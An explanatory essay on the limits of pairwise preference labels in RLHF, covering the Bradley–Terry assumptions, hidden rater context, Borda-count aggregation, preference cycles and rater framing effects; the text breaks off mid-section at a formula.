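# What pairwise preference labels leave out about human values

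## How a choice between two answers becomes a training label

A pairwise preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person, called the rater, chose. Developers of large language models collect many of these labels and train on them so that the model produces more answers like the ones raters chose. The labels are one of the main ways human judgement shapes a chatbot, and developers often describe the result as a model that fits human preferences, or even human values.

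A label records only which answer the rater chose. It leaves out the reason for the choice, how much it mattered, the circumstances in which the rater would have chosen the other answer, and whether the rater felt sure. Researchers could ask raters about these things, for instance in a semi-structured interview, where the interviewer prepares questions and is free to follow up, though interviews lose information too. How much the information missing from labels matters depends on how developers make the labels and what they do with them afterwards.

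### From text predictor to assistant

A language model starts as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training, a base model given a quiz question about the capital of Italy may respond with more quiz questions, because those usually follow one in its training text. Post-training is everything developers do next to turn this predictor into an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides post-training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, preference fine-tuning trains it on preference labels, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it using a program that checks whether its answers are correct.

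The best-known kind of preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which learns from preference labels to give any answer a single score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Researchers adopted the method for goals that nobody could write down as a formula. The main reference in Lambert's history is a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of software agents playing Atari games and the agents learned from the choices. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard procedure in 2022, and ChatGPT made it famous.

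Some earlier systems asked people to score an agent's actions directly. The main argument for using comparisons instead is that people can make them more reliably. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated only if a 7 means the same thing from every rater on every day. A comparison doesn't need that agreement because one person sees both answers side by side, and a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same answer. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But without a common scale, a comparison doesn't measure how much better one answer is than the other.

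### One label, from prompt to training

Suppose a user writes, "My sister has stopped answering my messages. Should I drive over?" Answer A tells the user to go, while answer B first asks what happened. A rater picks B because it respects the sister. The preference is mild, and the rater is unsure about it and would pick A if the sister might be in danger.

The rater here did not write the prompt. Lambert says it is an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and rate the answers, partly because people who judge answers to their own questions may reward flattery. But a rater who didn't write the prompt knows nothing about this particular sister and has to imagine a situation, and different raters may imagine different ones.

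Both answers come from a model, and because sampling involves chance, the same prompt yields two different texts. Developers prefer to collect labels on output from the model they are training or a closely related one, because each model writes differently and labels on an unrelated model's output transfer less well. The rater can therefore choose only from what the model generated. Perhaps the best reply would have asked when the sister last wrote and whether anyone else had heard from her, but if neither sample did so, the rater could not choose it. As Lambert stresses, the chosen answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

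Before rating begins, the developer and the company supplying the raters agree on written instructions, which are often long and spell out priorities and awkward cases. OpenAI published the ones it used for InstructGPT. A click therefore mixes the rater's own view with the employer's rules. If the instructions had put directness above tact, the rater might have picked A while privately siding with the sister, and the record would look like any other. Each extra question per comparison also adds to the cost of collecting labels. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries and puts a smaller one at around $500,000.

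The rater then clicks to record a choice. Some interfaces offer two buttons. Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, also offers a tie. Many labelling tools use a graded scale, either a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice because it has no middle. An early Anthropic interface also let raters write notes and rate the conversation overall. On the eight-point scale, where 1 means that A is far better and 8 means that B is, the rater in the sister case would click 5.

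Each training example is usually a triplet of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, which Pukdee and colleagues write as $(x, y^+, y^-)$. In the sister case, the triplet contains the user's message, the text of B as the chosen answer and the text of A as the rejected one.

To build a reward model from such triplets, developers take a language model, typically one that already follows instructions, and fit it with a small output layer that produces one number. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that the gap between the two scores fixes the probability of the choice. Reinforcement learning follows. The language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for what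 people want, developers also penalise the model for drifting far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_\theta(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

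Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, trains the language model directly on the triplets, without a separate reward model. Lambert describes it as a simpler way to solve the same problem. Both methods learn from triplets, so neither receives information that the triplets leave out.

Any one record has little effect on training because the datasets are large. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs.

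### What preference labels still do in 2026

Developers now use other signals alongside preference labels. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code, they use verifiable rewards. For open-ended requests such as the question about the sister, where nobody can write such a check, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a turn towards rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies to each answer. Language models also act as raters. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) gives human and machine labels the same format and notes that machine labels are relatively cheap but introduce bias wherever the machine's probability of choosing an answer differs from that of people.

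NVIDIA's reports on its open models are unusually specific about the mixture. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models, then trained a single student on their judgements of its output. The chat teacher went through several rounds of RLHF. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), one teacher was trained mainly by RLHF, on a blend that included newly collected preference data. It judged the student's output on 20% of the prompts in the first stage of this teacher-student training and 30% in the second. Most of the other prompts went to teachers for reasoning, computer tasks and vision.

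The reward model has also changed, and NVIDIA's version is a language model that writes out a comparison of two answers before scoring them. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it was trained on two collections of human preferences and a set of synthetic safety examples. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of this kind compares every pair of answers that the model in training gives to a prompt. A fixed set of human labels thus shapes a much larger number of machine judgments, and the judge has to get anything those labels lack from elsewhere, such as its pretraining or written principles.

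The closed laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training as aimed at the values in the company's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. It also lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company pays workers to do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that human feedback still plays a central role, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but reveal little about the process. Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. So the labels clearly still matter, but nobody outside the laboratories can measure how much.

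### Four points of loss

Information can be lost at four points between the rater's judgement and the trained model, and these losses have different remedies.

The rater only chooses between two answers and is never asked about respect for the sister or the exception for danger, so no later analysis of that one record can recover the rater's views on them. Learning those views would require asking a different question or showing a different pair of answers.

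The developer also asks for some information and then leaves it out of the training record, such as the rater's 5 on the eight-point scale. Lambert reports that Anthropic's early work, like other projects, reduced the scale to a binary signal for the reward model, so a 5 and an 8 become the same triplet. The training record can also omit raters' notes. This loss is sometimes reversible, since many teams keep ratings as metadata and someone can go back to the raw file.

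Developers lose information in a third way when they merge labels. If six of ten raters choose answer B about the sister and four choose A, a developer who wants one label per pair takes the majority and records "B over A", as if all ten had agreed. Merging can also happen within a single judgement. When the judge in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* receives several principles, it scores the answers on each and then overall, but only the overall score serves as a reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* instead takes the mean of the scores on separate criteria. Every criterion then counts, but an answer that is middling on all of them can still tie with one that is excellent on half and poor on the rest.

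Finally, the data can contain information that the model cannot recover. Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data of the given kind would determine its value. Suppose the developer stores every vote with an anonymous number for the rater, and over many prompts like the one about the sister, 70% of votes go to the answer that asks first. Every rater might favor that answer about seven times in ten, or seven raters in ten might always favor it while the other three never do. The rater numbers make the two cases easy to distinguish, but a reward model with one score per answer ignores those numbers and fits the same score gap in both.

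Pukdee and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted choices. So however many comparisons there are, and however accurate, they can't show whether two answers are both good or both poor.

### One label and many labels

Once the prompt and the two answers are given, a binary label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. If the chance that a rater picks B is $p$, the exact amount is

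$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A choice between two answers carries one bit of information when raters are equally likely to pick either, and about 0.47 bits when nine in ten would pick B. Identifying which of four equally likely reasons lay behind the choice would take two bits. However well the interface is designed, a single click therefore cannot record the rater's reason along with how mild the preference was, what exceptions it had and how much the rater doubted it.

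It would be a mistake to conclude that a million labels know as little as one. Pukdee and colleagues define what a whole collection of triplets encodes, the conditional preference distribution. For the sister case it is

$$\omega(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{P(x, B, A)}{P(x, B, A) + P(x, A, B)}$$

where $P(x, B, A)$ is the probability of a record with B chosen and A rejected, and $P(x, A, B)$ that of the reverse. If a hundred raters see the pair and seventy choose B, the estimate is 0.7. No single record contains that number or anything like it.

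A collection of labels can also show exceptions. Suppose other prompts in the dataset mention that the sister has a heart condition, or that she did not turn up for work, and raters of those prompts mostly choose the answer that says to go. Because the prompts vary in this way, the data contains the exception for danger, although no rater was asked about it or stated it. A reward model can then learn to score "go" higher when a prompt contains such signs.

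This works only where someone has collected the right comparisons. The distribution that Pukdee and colleagues define exists only for pairs that occur in the data. If no prompt hints at danger, the data doesn't include the exception and the model has to extrapolate. Reasons are harder to recover than exceptions because several reasons can explain the same choices. A preference for answers like B could come from respect for the sister, a liking for questions, or the taste for longer answers that Lambert lists among the known biases of preference data. Telling these reasons apart requires pairs in which they favor different answers, such as a short answer that respects the sister and a long one that does not.

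A dataset can lose information that individual votes recorded, and it can also reveal information that no single label contains. When ten raters vote on one pair, each vote may be accurate, yet the majority label still erases the split between them. But ten thousand choices on well-chosen pairs, recorded without explanation, may together reveal a condition that none of the raters would have thought to write down. No preference label includes the rater's reasons, but this is a flaw in the dataset only if its comparisons, taken together, don't settle what those reasons were.

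## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about the person choosing

A triplet records which of two answers a rater preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. To get that number, developers have to assume something about how the rater's choice depends on how much they like each answer. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a one-line formula that makes fairly detailed assumptions about the rater.

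### The formula and where it comes from

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the model is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater chooses A, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Solving for the gap turns a choice rate $p$ into the logarithm of the odds:

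$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Share of choices going to A | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two options' scores grows by 1.10 each time the odds of choosing one over the other triple. Raising the share of people who choose an option from 50% to 75% therefore widens the gap about as much as raising it from 99% to 99.7%, although the first increase changes a quarter of all choices and the second changes fewer than one in a hundred.

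Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) describes its original purpose as ranking sports teams, where a score stands for ability and every match is partly luck. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed a more general rule, that people choose an option with probability proportional to its utility, meaning its worth to them. If the utility of each option A is $e^{r(A)}$, Luce's rule for two options is the Bradley–Terry formula. Economists call the same equation a binary logit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces DPO back to Daniel McFadden's work on choice in the 1970s.

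The formula also follows from a story about a noisy rater. Suppose the rater's impression of A is its true score plus a random error, $r(A) + \varepsilon_A$, and likewise for B. The error covers anything that shifts the impression on the day, such as a skimmed paragraph. The rater picks whichever answer makes the better impression, so A wins when

$$\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < r(A) - r(B)$$

Sun and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with a spread of one unit, the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve, and A wins with probability $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$. If the errors follow an ordinary bell curve, the result is instead a model that Thurstone published in 1927. Sun and colleagues attribute the choice of the logistic version to mathematical convenience and a better fit, though evidence on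 what people would pay for the better answer gives some reason to doubt the logistic shape.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)\big]$$

over the triplets. The loss is large when the chosen answer has the lower score, and it shrinks as the chosen answer pulls ahead. If one pair comes up many times and 75% of its labels favour A, the labels for A widen the gap, the labels for B narrow it, and the two effects balance at 1.10.

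### What the formula requires of raters

The most obvious assumption is that each answer has one score per prompt. Everything a rater cares about in the reply about the sister, such as respect for her or speed in an emergency, has to be combined into that score before the answers are compared.

The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. It even determines how often they must choose A over C, because score gaps add and odds therefore multiply. If raters choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, they must choose A over C 90% of the time (3 to 1 times 3 to 1 is 9 to 1). If they chose A over C only 80% of the time, their preferences would still be coherent by everyday standards, but no set of scores would fit all three percentages.

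The gap between A and B must not depend on which other answers exist. The errors must have the same spread for every rater and prompt, because the model measures scores in units of that spread. A hurried rater whose errors are twice as large needs twice the difference in quality to reach the same 75%, and we can't use the record to distinguish this rater from a careful one with a milder preference. Finally, the raters must be interchangeable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this assumption "no annotator effects" and adds that the model's assumptions often fail in practice.

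Pukdee and colleagues reduce the requirements to one condition on the data. There has to be a positive weight $h$ for every answer such that, for every pair in the dataset,

$$\frac{P(x, A, B)}{P(x, B, A)} = \frac{h(x, A)}{h(x, B)}$$

The left side is how often A beats B divided by how often B beats A. The condition holds if each answer has the same weight in every comparison. Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to guarantee it: draw the winners from one source and, independently, the losers from another. Some developers do this when they pair the output of a strong model with that of a weak one. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, and an answer's score measures how much more likely the winners' source was than the losers' source to produce it. Since this works without anyone holding a preference, a good fit is weak evidence that raters mentally score answers.

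When the condition fails, training still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores belong to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice rates, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Two developers could therefore get different scores from the same people judging the same answers if they collected the pairs in different proportions.

Even when all the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions hold, preference labels determine only the gaps in value between replies to the same prompt. The values themselves are known only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Rawat gives the example of an operator deciding whether to keep or replace an engine. Keeping it is worth 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it is worth −0.5 at either. Rawat works out the policy these values imply, then uses DPO's formula to recover the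 values from the policy. The recovered gaps between keeping and replacing are correct, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But the recovered value of keeping the engine is 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, which reverses the original order. Similarly, if a reward model gives 3 to a reply about the sister and 1 to a reply about tax, its labels provide no grounds for concluding that the first user was better served.

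Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues tried this with simulated raters, and it produced better reward models than the usual same-prompt pairs, especially when the two answers to a prompt were similar.

### Three ways to arrive at 75%

Suppose 75% of the labels on the prompt about the sister go to the answer that first asks what happened. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that answer's score is 1.10 higher than the other's, but at least three quite different groups of people could have produced those labels.

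As with the earlier 70% split, every rater may be undecided, or three in four may firmly want the assistant to ask and the rest firmly want it to tell the user to drive over. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the choice rate in the second way, with all the randomness coming from which person the developer asked. Or all the raters may agree that the assistant should ask first unless she might be in danger, and a quarter of them may have pictured danger when they read the prompt.

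A sensible assistant would act differently in each case. If raters waver, the two answers are about equally good. If they are divided, any fixed policy will consistently disappoint a minority, and it would help to know which kind of user is asking. If the preference is conditional, the raters don't disagree, and the assistant needs to learn more about the sister.

Asking the same people again would help to separate raters who waver from raters who are firm. A rater who picks an answer with probability 0.75, independently each time, repeats the earlier choice with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 62.5%, while a firm rater always repeats it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had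 first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time (17 of 29 cases) when they had called it slightly better. Some of the changed judgements may have been moves to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, and ten people is a very small sample. Still, wavering seems to be common, and it was more common when the preference was mild, as the noisy-rater story predicts.

Having a rater label the same pair again can't show whether their preference is firm or depends on a situation they imagined, because a rater who imagines the same danger both times will make the same choice. To tell the difference, the developer has to state the situation in the prompt and see whether the choice changes.

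Anonymous pairs also do not reveal what kinds of rater there are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices from mixed raters do not identify the mixture, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers. For example, if half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The pairwise data are identical, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first group and A is nobody's favourite in the second.

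### When each pair has a single label

All of this assumes a choice rate to interpret, which chatbot training data usually lack. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public leaderboards, where users had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, with each model in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In preference data, an answer is typically compared with only one other answer, once. $N$ answers therefore yield about $N/2$ comparisons, but estimating $N$ separate scores takes a number that grows like $N \log N$.

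A single label on the sister prompt records 100% for the winner and 0% for the loser, so the gap of 1.10 has to come from other prompts. The reward model scores every answer's text with the same parameters, so it can't set the gap for one pair without changing many others. If answers that ask before advising won about three quarters of the time across thousands of pairs that the network represents similarly, the gap for this pair will settle near 1.10. In the 1970s, statisticians similarly predicted a sports team's ability from features such as its line-up.

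The fitted probability therefore describes a class of comparisons, and the network's internal features determine which comparisons belong to it. If no feature separates a sister who is sulking from one who may be ill, the network pools the two cases and outputs a probability in between. Sun and colleagues prove that a large enough network recovers the true differences in score as labels accumulate, but their proof assumes that the true score varies smoothly with the network's input features.

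Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work through the case where raters always prefer one answer. The Bradley–Terry model gives that answer a probability of 1 only if the gap between the two answers' scores is infinite, so training keeps widening the gap unless generalising from other examples limits it. With an infinite gap, the penalty meant to keep the language model near its starting point has no effect. However strong the penalty is, the best policy never produces the losing answer. Small samples create the same problem when raters disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time, and the data will then look unanimous.

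DPO is more exposed to this than RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice fit their data imperfectly, partly because developers deliberately restrain them, and that this keeps the gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Their alternative, IPO, replaces the log odds with the choice rate, so that moving from 99% to 100% counts as only one percentage point. They tested it on small artificial problems. IPO keeps the gaps from growing without limit, but it doesn't identify which of the pairs that looked unanimous really were.

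### Hidden context and the Borda count

If raters are interchangeable, a reward model estimates something they share. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what it estimates when raters differ. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, which instructions they followed or what situation they imagined. Let $u(a, z)$ be the utility of answer $a$ in hidden context $z$. In each context the rater picks the answer with the higher utility, but the data show only $p(a, b)$, the share of choices in which $a$ beats $b$, averaged over contexts.

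Their main theorem says that the fitted scores put answers in the order of their Borda count,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

which is the average rate at which $a$ beats the other answers in the set $\mathcal{A}$. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat on each ballot. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly at random and scores free to take any value, with a small penalty to keep them finite. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, but in a simulation the fitted scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from average utility.

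The count registers that an answer won and ignores by how much. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always picks their own favourite. A wins 60% of the labels, so the fitted gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41 in favour of A. The average utility of A minus that of B is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$$

The reward model ranks A first, although B is better by 3.4 units on average. More labels would not help, because the labels would have been the same if the minority had preferred B by half a unit instead of 10, and A would then have been better by 0.4 units on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons alone.

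The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Low-income students are then less likely to see information they may need to afford college, just so that the majority can read a little less.

Average utility is not obviously the right target either. It requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which many economists refuse to do, and it gives great influence to whoever feels, or claims to feel, most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count in effect converts each person's utilities into percentiles before averaging them. This mutes extreme preferences, which does harm in the Pell Grant case but could protect people where a few want something dangerous. They also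 find that the fitted order matches average utility if hidden context only adds random variation of the same kind to every answer. That may well describe raters who waver, but it doesn't describe a minority with a large and specific stake.

With two answers, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, but with three, an answer that a majority ranks first can lose. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour earns a point each time someone ranks it above another, so red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

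For a chatbot, whatever weak answers happen to be sampled play the role of green. They can change the order of two good answers without changing anyone's opinion of either, which the assumption about other options rules out. People can also gain under this rule by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like blue pretended to rank red last, the totals would be blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and blue would win.

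The clearest evidence from real preference data comes from comparisons made under different instructions. In some comparisons in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in others they chose the less harmful one. The training record does not include which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the dataset and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

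| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels nearly always scored the safe answer higher, and adding the helpfulness labels undid much of that effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, as one remedy, a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer.

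### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues offer the best defence of treating scores this loosely. A developer uses a reward model to find good answers and doesn't need to predict how many raters would agree. Any scores that rank the answers correctly will give the same best answer, so stretching or squeezing the scale does no harm. On this view, most complaints about the Bradley–Terry model's probabilities are irrelevant.

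They back the argument with more than 12,000 training runs comparing Bradley–Terry reward models with a simpler method that takes each answer separately and predicts whether it won its comparison. When choosing from 500 generated answers, the simpler method generally picked better ones. Bradley–Terry did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

For picking the best of 500 the defence is sound, because that procedure uses nothing except the order. RLHF uses more. Its objective adds the score to a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the policy that maximises the sum is

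$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

so the size of a gap decides how far the model moves. Take a gap of 1.10, the 3-to-1 preference. With $\beta = 1$, training triples the odds of the better answer relative to the worse one. With $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by $3^{10}$, about 59,000, and the worse answer practically disappears. A developer can adjust $\beta$ to compensate if all the gaps are too large by the same factor. No single $\beta$ compensates for gaps that are too large on some prompts and too small on others, which is what raters with unequal noise would produce. Size matters again when a developer averages scores for several criteria, since the criterion with the widest gaps will dominate.

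A harder problem is whether the order itself is right. Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has one true utility and that a rater is more likely than not to pick the better answer, increasingly so as the difference grows. Under that assumption, the majority is right about every pair. In the 60–40 example, however, the majority prefers the answer with the lower average utility, so a model that perfectly reproduces the majority's order is wrong by that standard. The 12,000 runs could not test for this problem because their raters were other reward models with random errors added according to the same assumption, so hidden context could not arise. The simpler method has the same problem, because the probability that an answer wins against a randomly drawn rival is its Borda count.

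### Preferences that run in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, so if A scores above B and B above C, C can't score above A. But a group's majority preferences can be circular even when every member's preferences are consistent. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

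The Bradley–Terry model that best fits these three people's choices gives all the colours the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair divides two to one. The fit also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If the dataset contained no comparisons of green with red, the model would score red above blue and blue above green, and it would predict that 80% of choices between red and green go to red, when the true figure is a third.

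*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a set of scores can match the majority on every pair of answers if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It also shows that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, provided there are at least three raters and each rater's ranking comes from a broad family of random models. This second result applies when the number of raters stays fixed while the list of answers gets longer. Among hundreds of answers of similar quality, three raters will produce a cycle somewhere more or less by chance, and it need not involve the best answers.

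A single person's preferences may also form a cycle if a different quality decides each comparison. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs such cases from a public dataset of answers rated on several qualities. The first answer might beat the second on helpfulness, the second beat the third on honesty, and the third beat the first on following instructions. Any single-score model must get at least one of those three pairs wrong. Because the paper constructs these cases, it shows that such cycles are possible but not how often raters produce them.

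The measured rates of cycles come from language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of preferences over long answers, found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's testable judgments, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. Newer models have since replaced all three. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) traced a significant part, but not all, of the inconsistency to position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that a model's answers can mix several orderings which are each consistent but look like a cycle when pooled, as in the Ana, Bob and Carla example but within a single model. None of these figures transfers to human raters, and the case that people's preferences over chatbot answers are seriously cyclic rests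 more on theory than on counts.

How much this matters depends on how far preferences depart from the model, as well as how often. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) measure the part of a preference pattern that no scores can express. The version of their measure most relevant here is the largest error that remains after choosing the scores whose differences come closest to the log odds for every pair. This error is zero for data that fit the Bradley–Terry model. For Ana, Bob and Carla it is 0.69, the full log odds of a two-to-one split, so the scores capture none of the pattern. Koriyama and Liang prove that when this error is small, ordinary RLHF gives results close to those of methods that work directly from pairwise preferences.

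The best known of those methods, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people would prefer to those of any rival model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that it approximates a voting rule that picks blue in their five-person case. For Ana, Bob and Carla, that rule picks each colour a third of the time. The method therefore handles cycles and irrelevant alternatives, but it would still choose A in the 60–40 example, because the labels don't record that the minority cared ten times as much.

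### What raters compare

The formula assumes that raters compare the quantity the developer has in mind. In longer tasks, this could be one of several quantities. Most RLHF assumes that people compare the total reward in each of the two clips they see. In a different model, people judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. Earlier work by Knox and colleagues found that regret describes people's choices better than total reward does.

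A similar difference can arise in the case of the sister. A rater who judges each answer only by the help it already contains may prefer the one that says to drive over, because the one that asks what happened contains no advice. A rater who considers where the conversation is heading may prefer the question, even though both raters could want the same outcome for the user.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how easily people move between such standards. Participants compared paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid, where each move lost a point, each coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. The researchers taught everyone these values first, so any difference between groups had to come from how people used them. In one experiment, with 124 participants after exclusions, one group saw the total reward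 beside each path, another saw the regret, and a third saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but the choices of those who saw them moved significantly towards whichever measure they were shown.

Training people to judge by total reward or by regret also worked, with ten participants in each group. When participants then moved to a new game, the training in total reward carried over but the training in regret did not, possibly because the second task was tiring. Rewording the question alone had weaker effects, which were statistically significant only for some standards and settings.

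A grid with known point values is very different from a chatbot, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the rival standards mostly coincide for single replies. They expect the difference to matter for longer tasks, which developers now give to language models acting as agents. Their finding that the same values can produce different labels when the screen or briefing changes applies more directly to chatbots. In the formula, $r$ includes the effects of the screen and briefing along with the person's values.

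Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating preference labels as survey answers, which depend partly on how the question is asked. They also cite experiments in which people who believed their responses would train an AI system sometimes went against their own judgement to teach it a norm. A score fitted to such a label reflects what the rater thought the machine should learn, though they might have preferred the other answer for their own use.

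## The reasons behind a choice

Suppose the screen and the briefing had no influence, and the rater picked answer B about the sister purely out of respect for her. Suppose B was also longer and gentler, and more cautious because it gave no advice before learning the facts. A rater who cared only about length, tone or caution would have produced the same triplet.

The difference appears on later prompts. Suppose one user asks whether to talk a brother out of moving abroad. Answer C is short and curt, and says that the decision is his and that the user should find out what he has planned before commenting. Answer D is long and warm, and offers ways to change his mind. Another user's mother has stopped driving and won't explain why. Answer E is short and kind, and advises waiting until she wants to talk. Answer F is long and blunt, and advises getting the facts first, from her doctor if necessary.

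| Reason for choosing B | Choice about the brother | Choice about the mother |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the relative | C | E |
| Caution | C | F |
| Gentle tone | D | E |
| Length | D | F |

Each reason predicts a different combination of choices, so if a rater had only one of these reasons and applied it consistently, two more comparisons would reveal it. Real raters weigh several things at once and are not always consistent, so working out their reasons takes many more comparisons.

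### How a reward model learns the wrong feature

Most datasets contain few pairs designed to separate reasons in this way. Take a very simple reward model that scores answers on two features, respect and length, and suppose that the more respectful answer is also the longer one in every training pair. If 75% of labels favour that answer, training looks for weights that satisfy

$$w_R\, d_R + w_L\, d_L = 1.10$$

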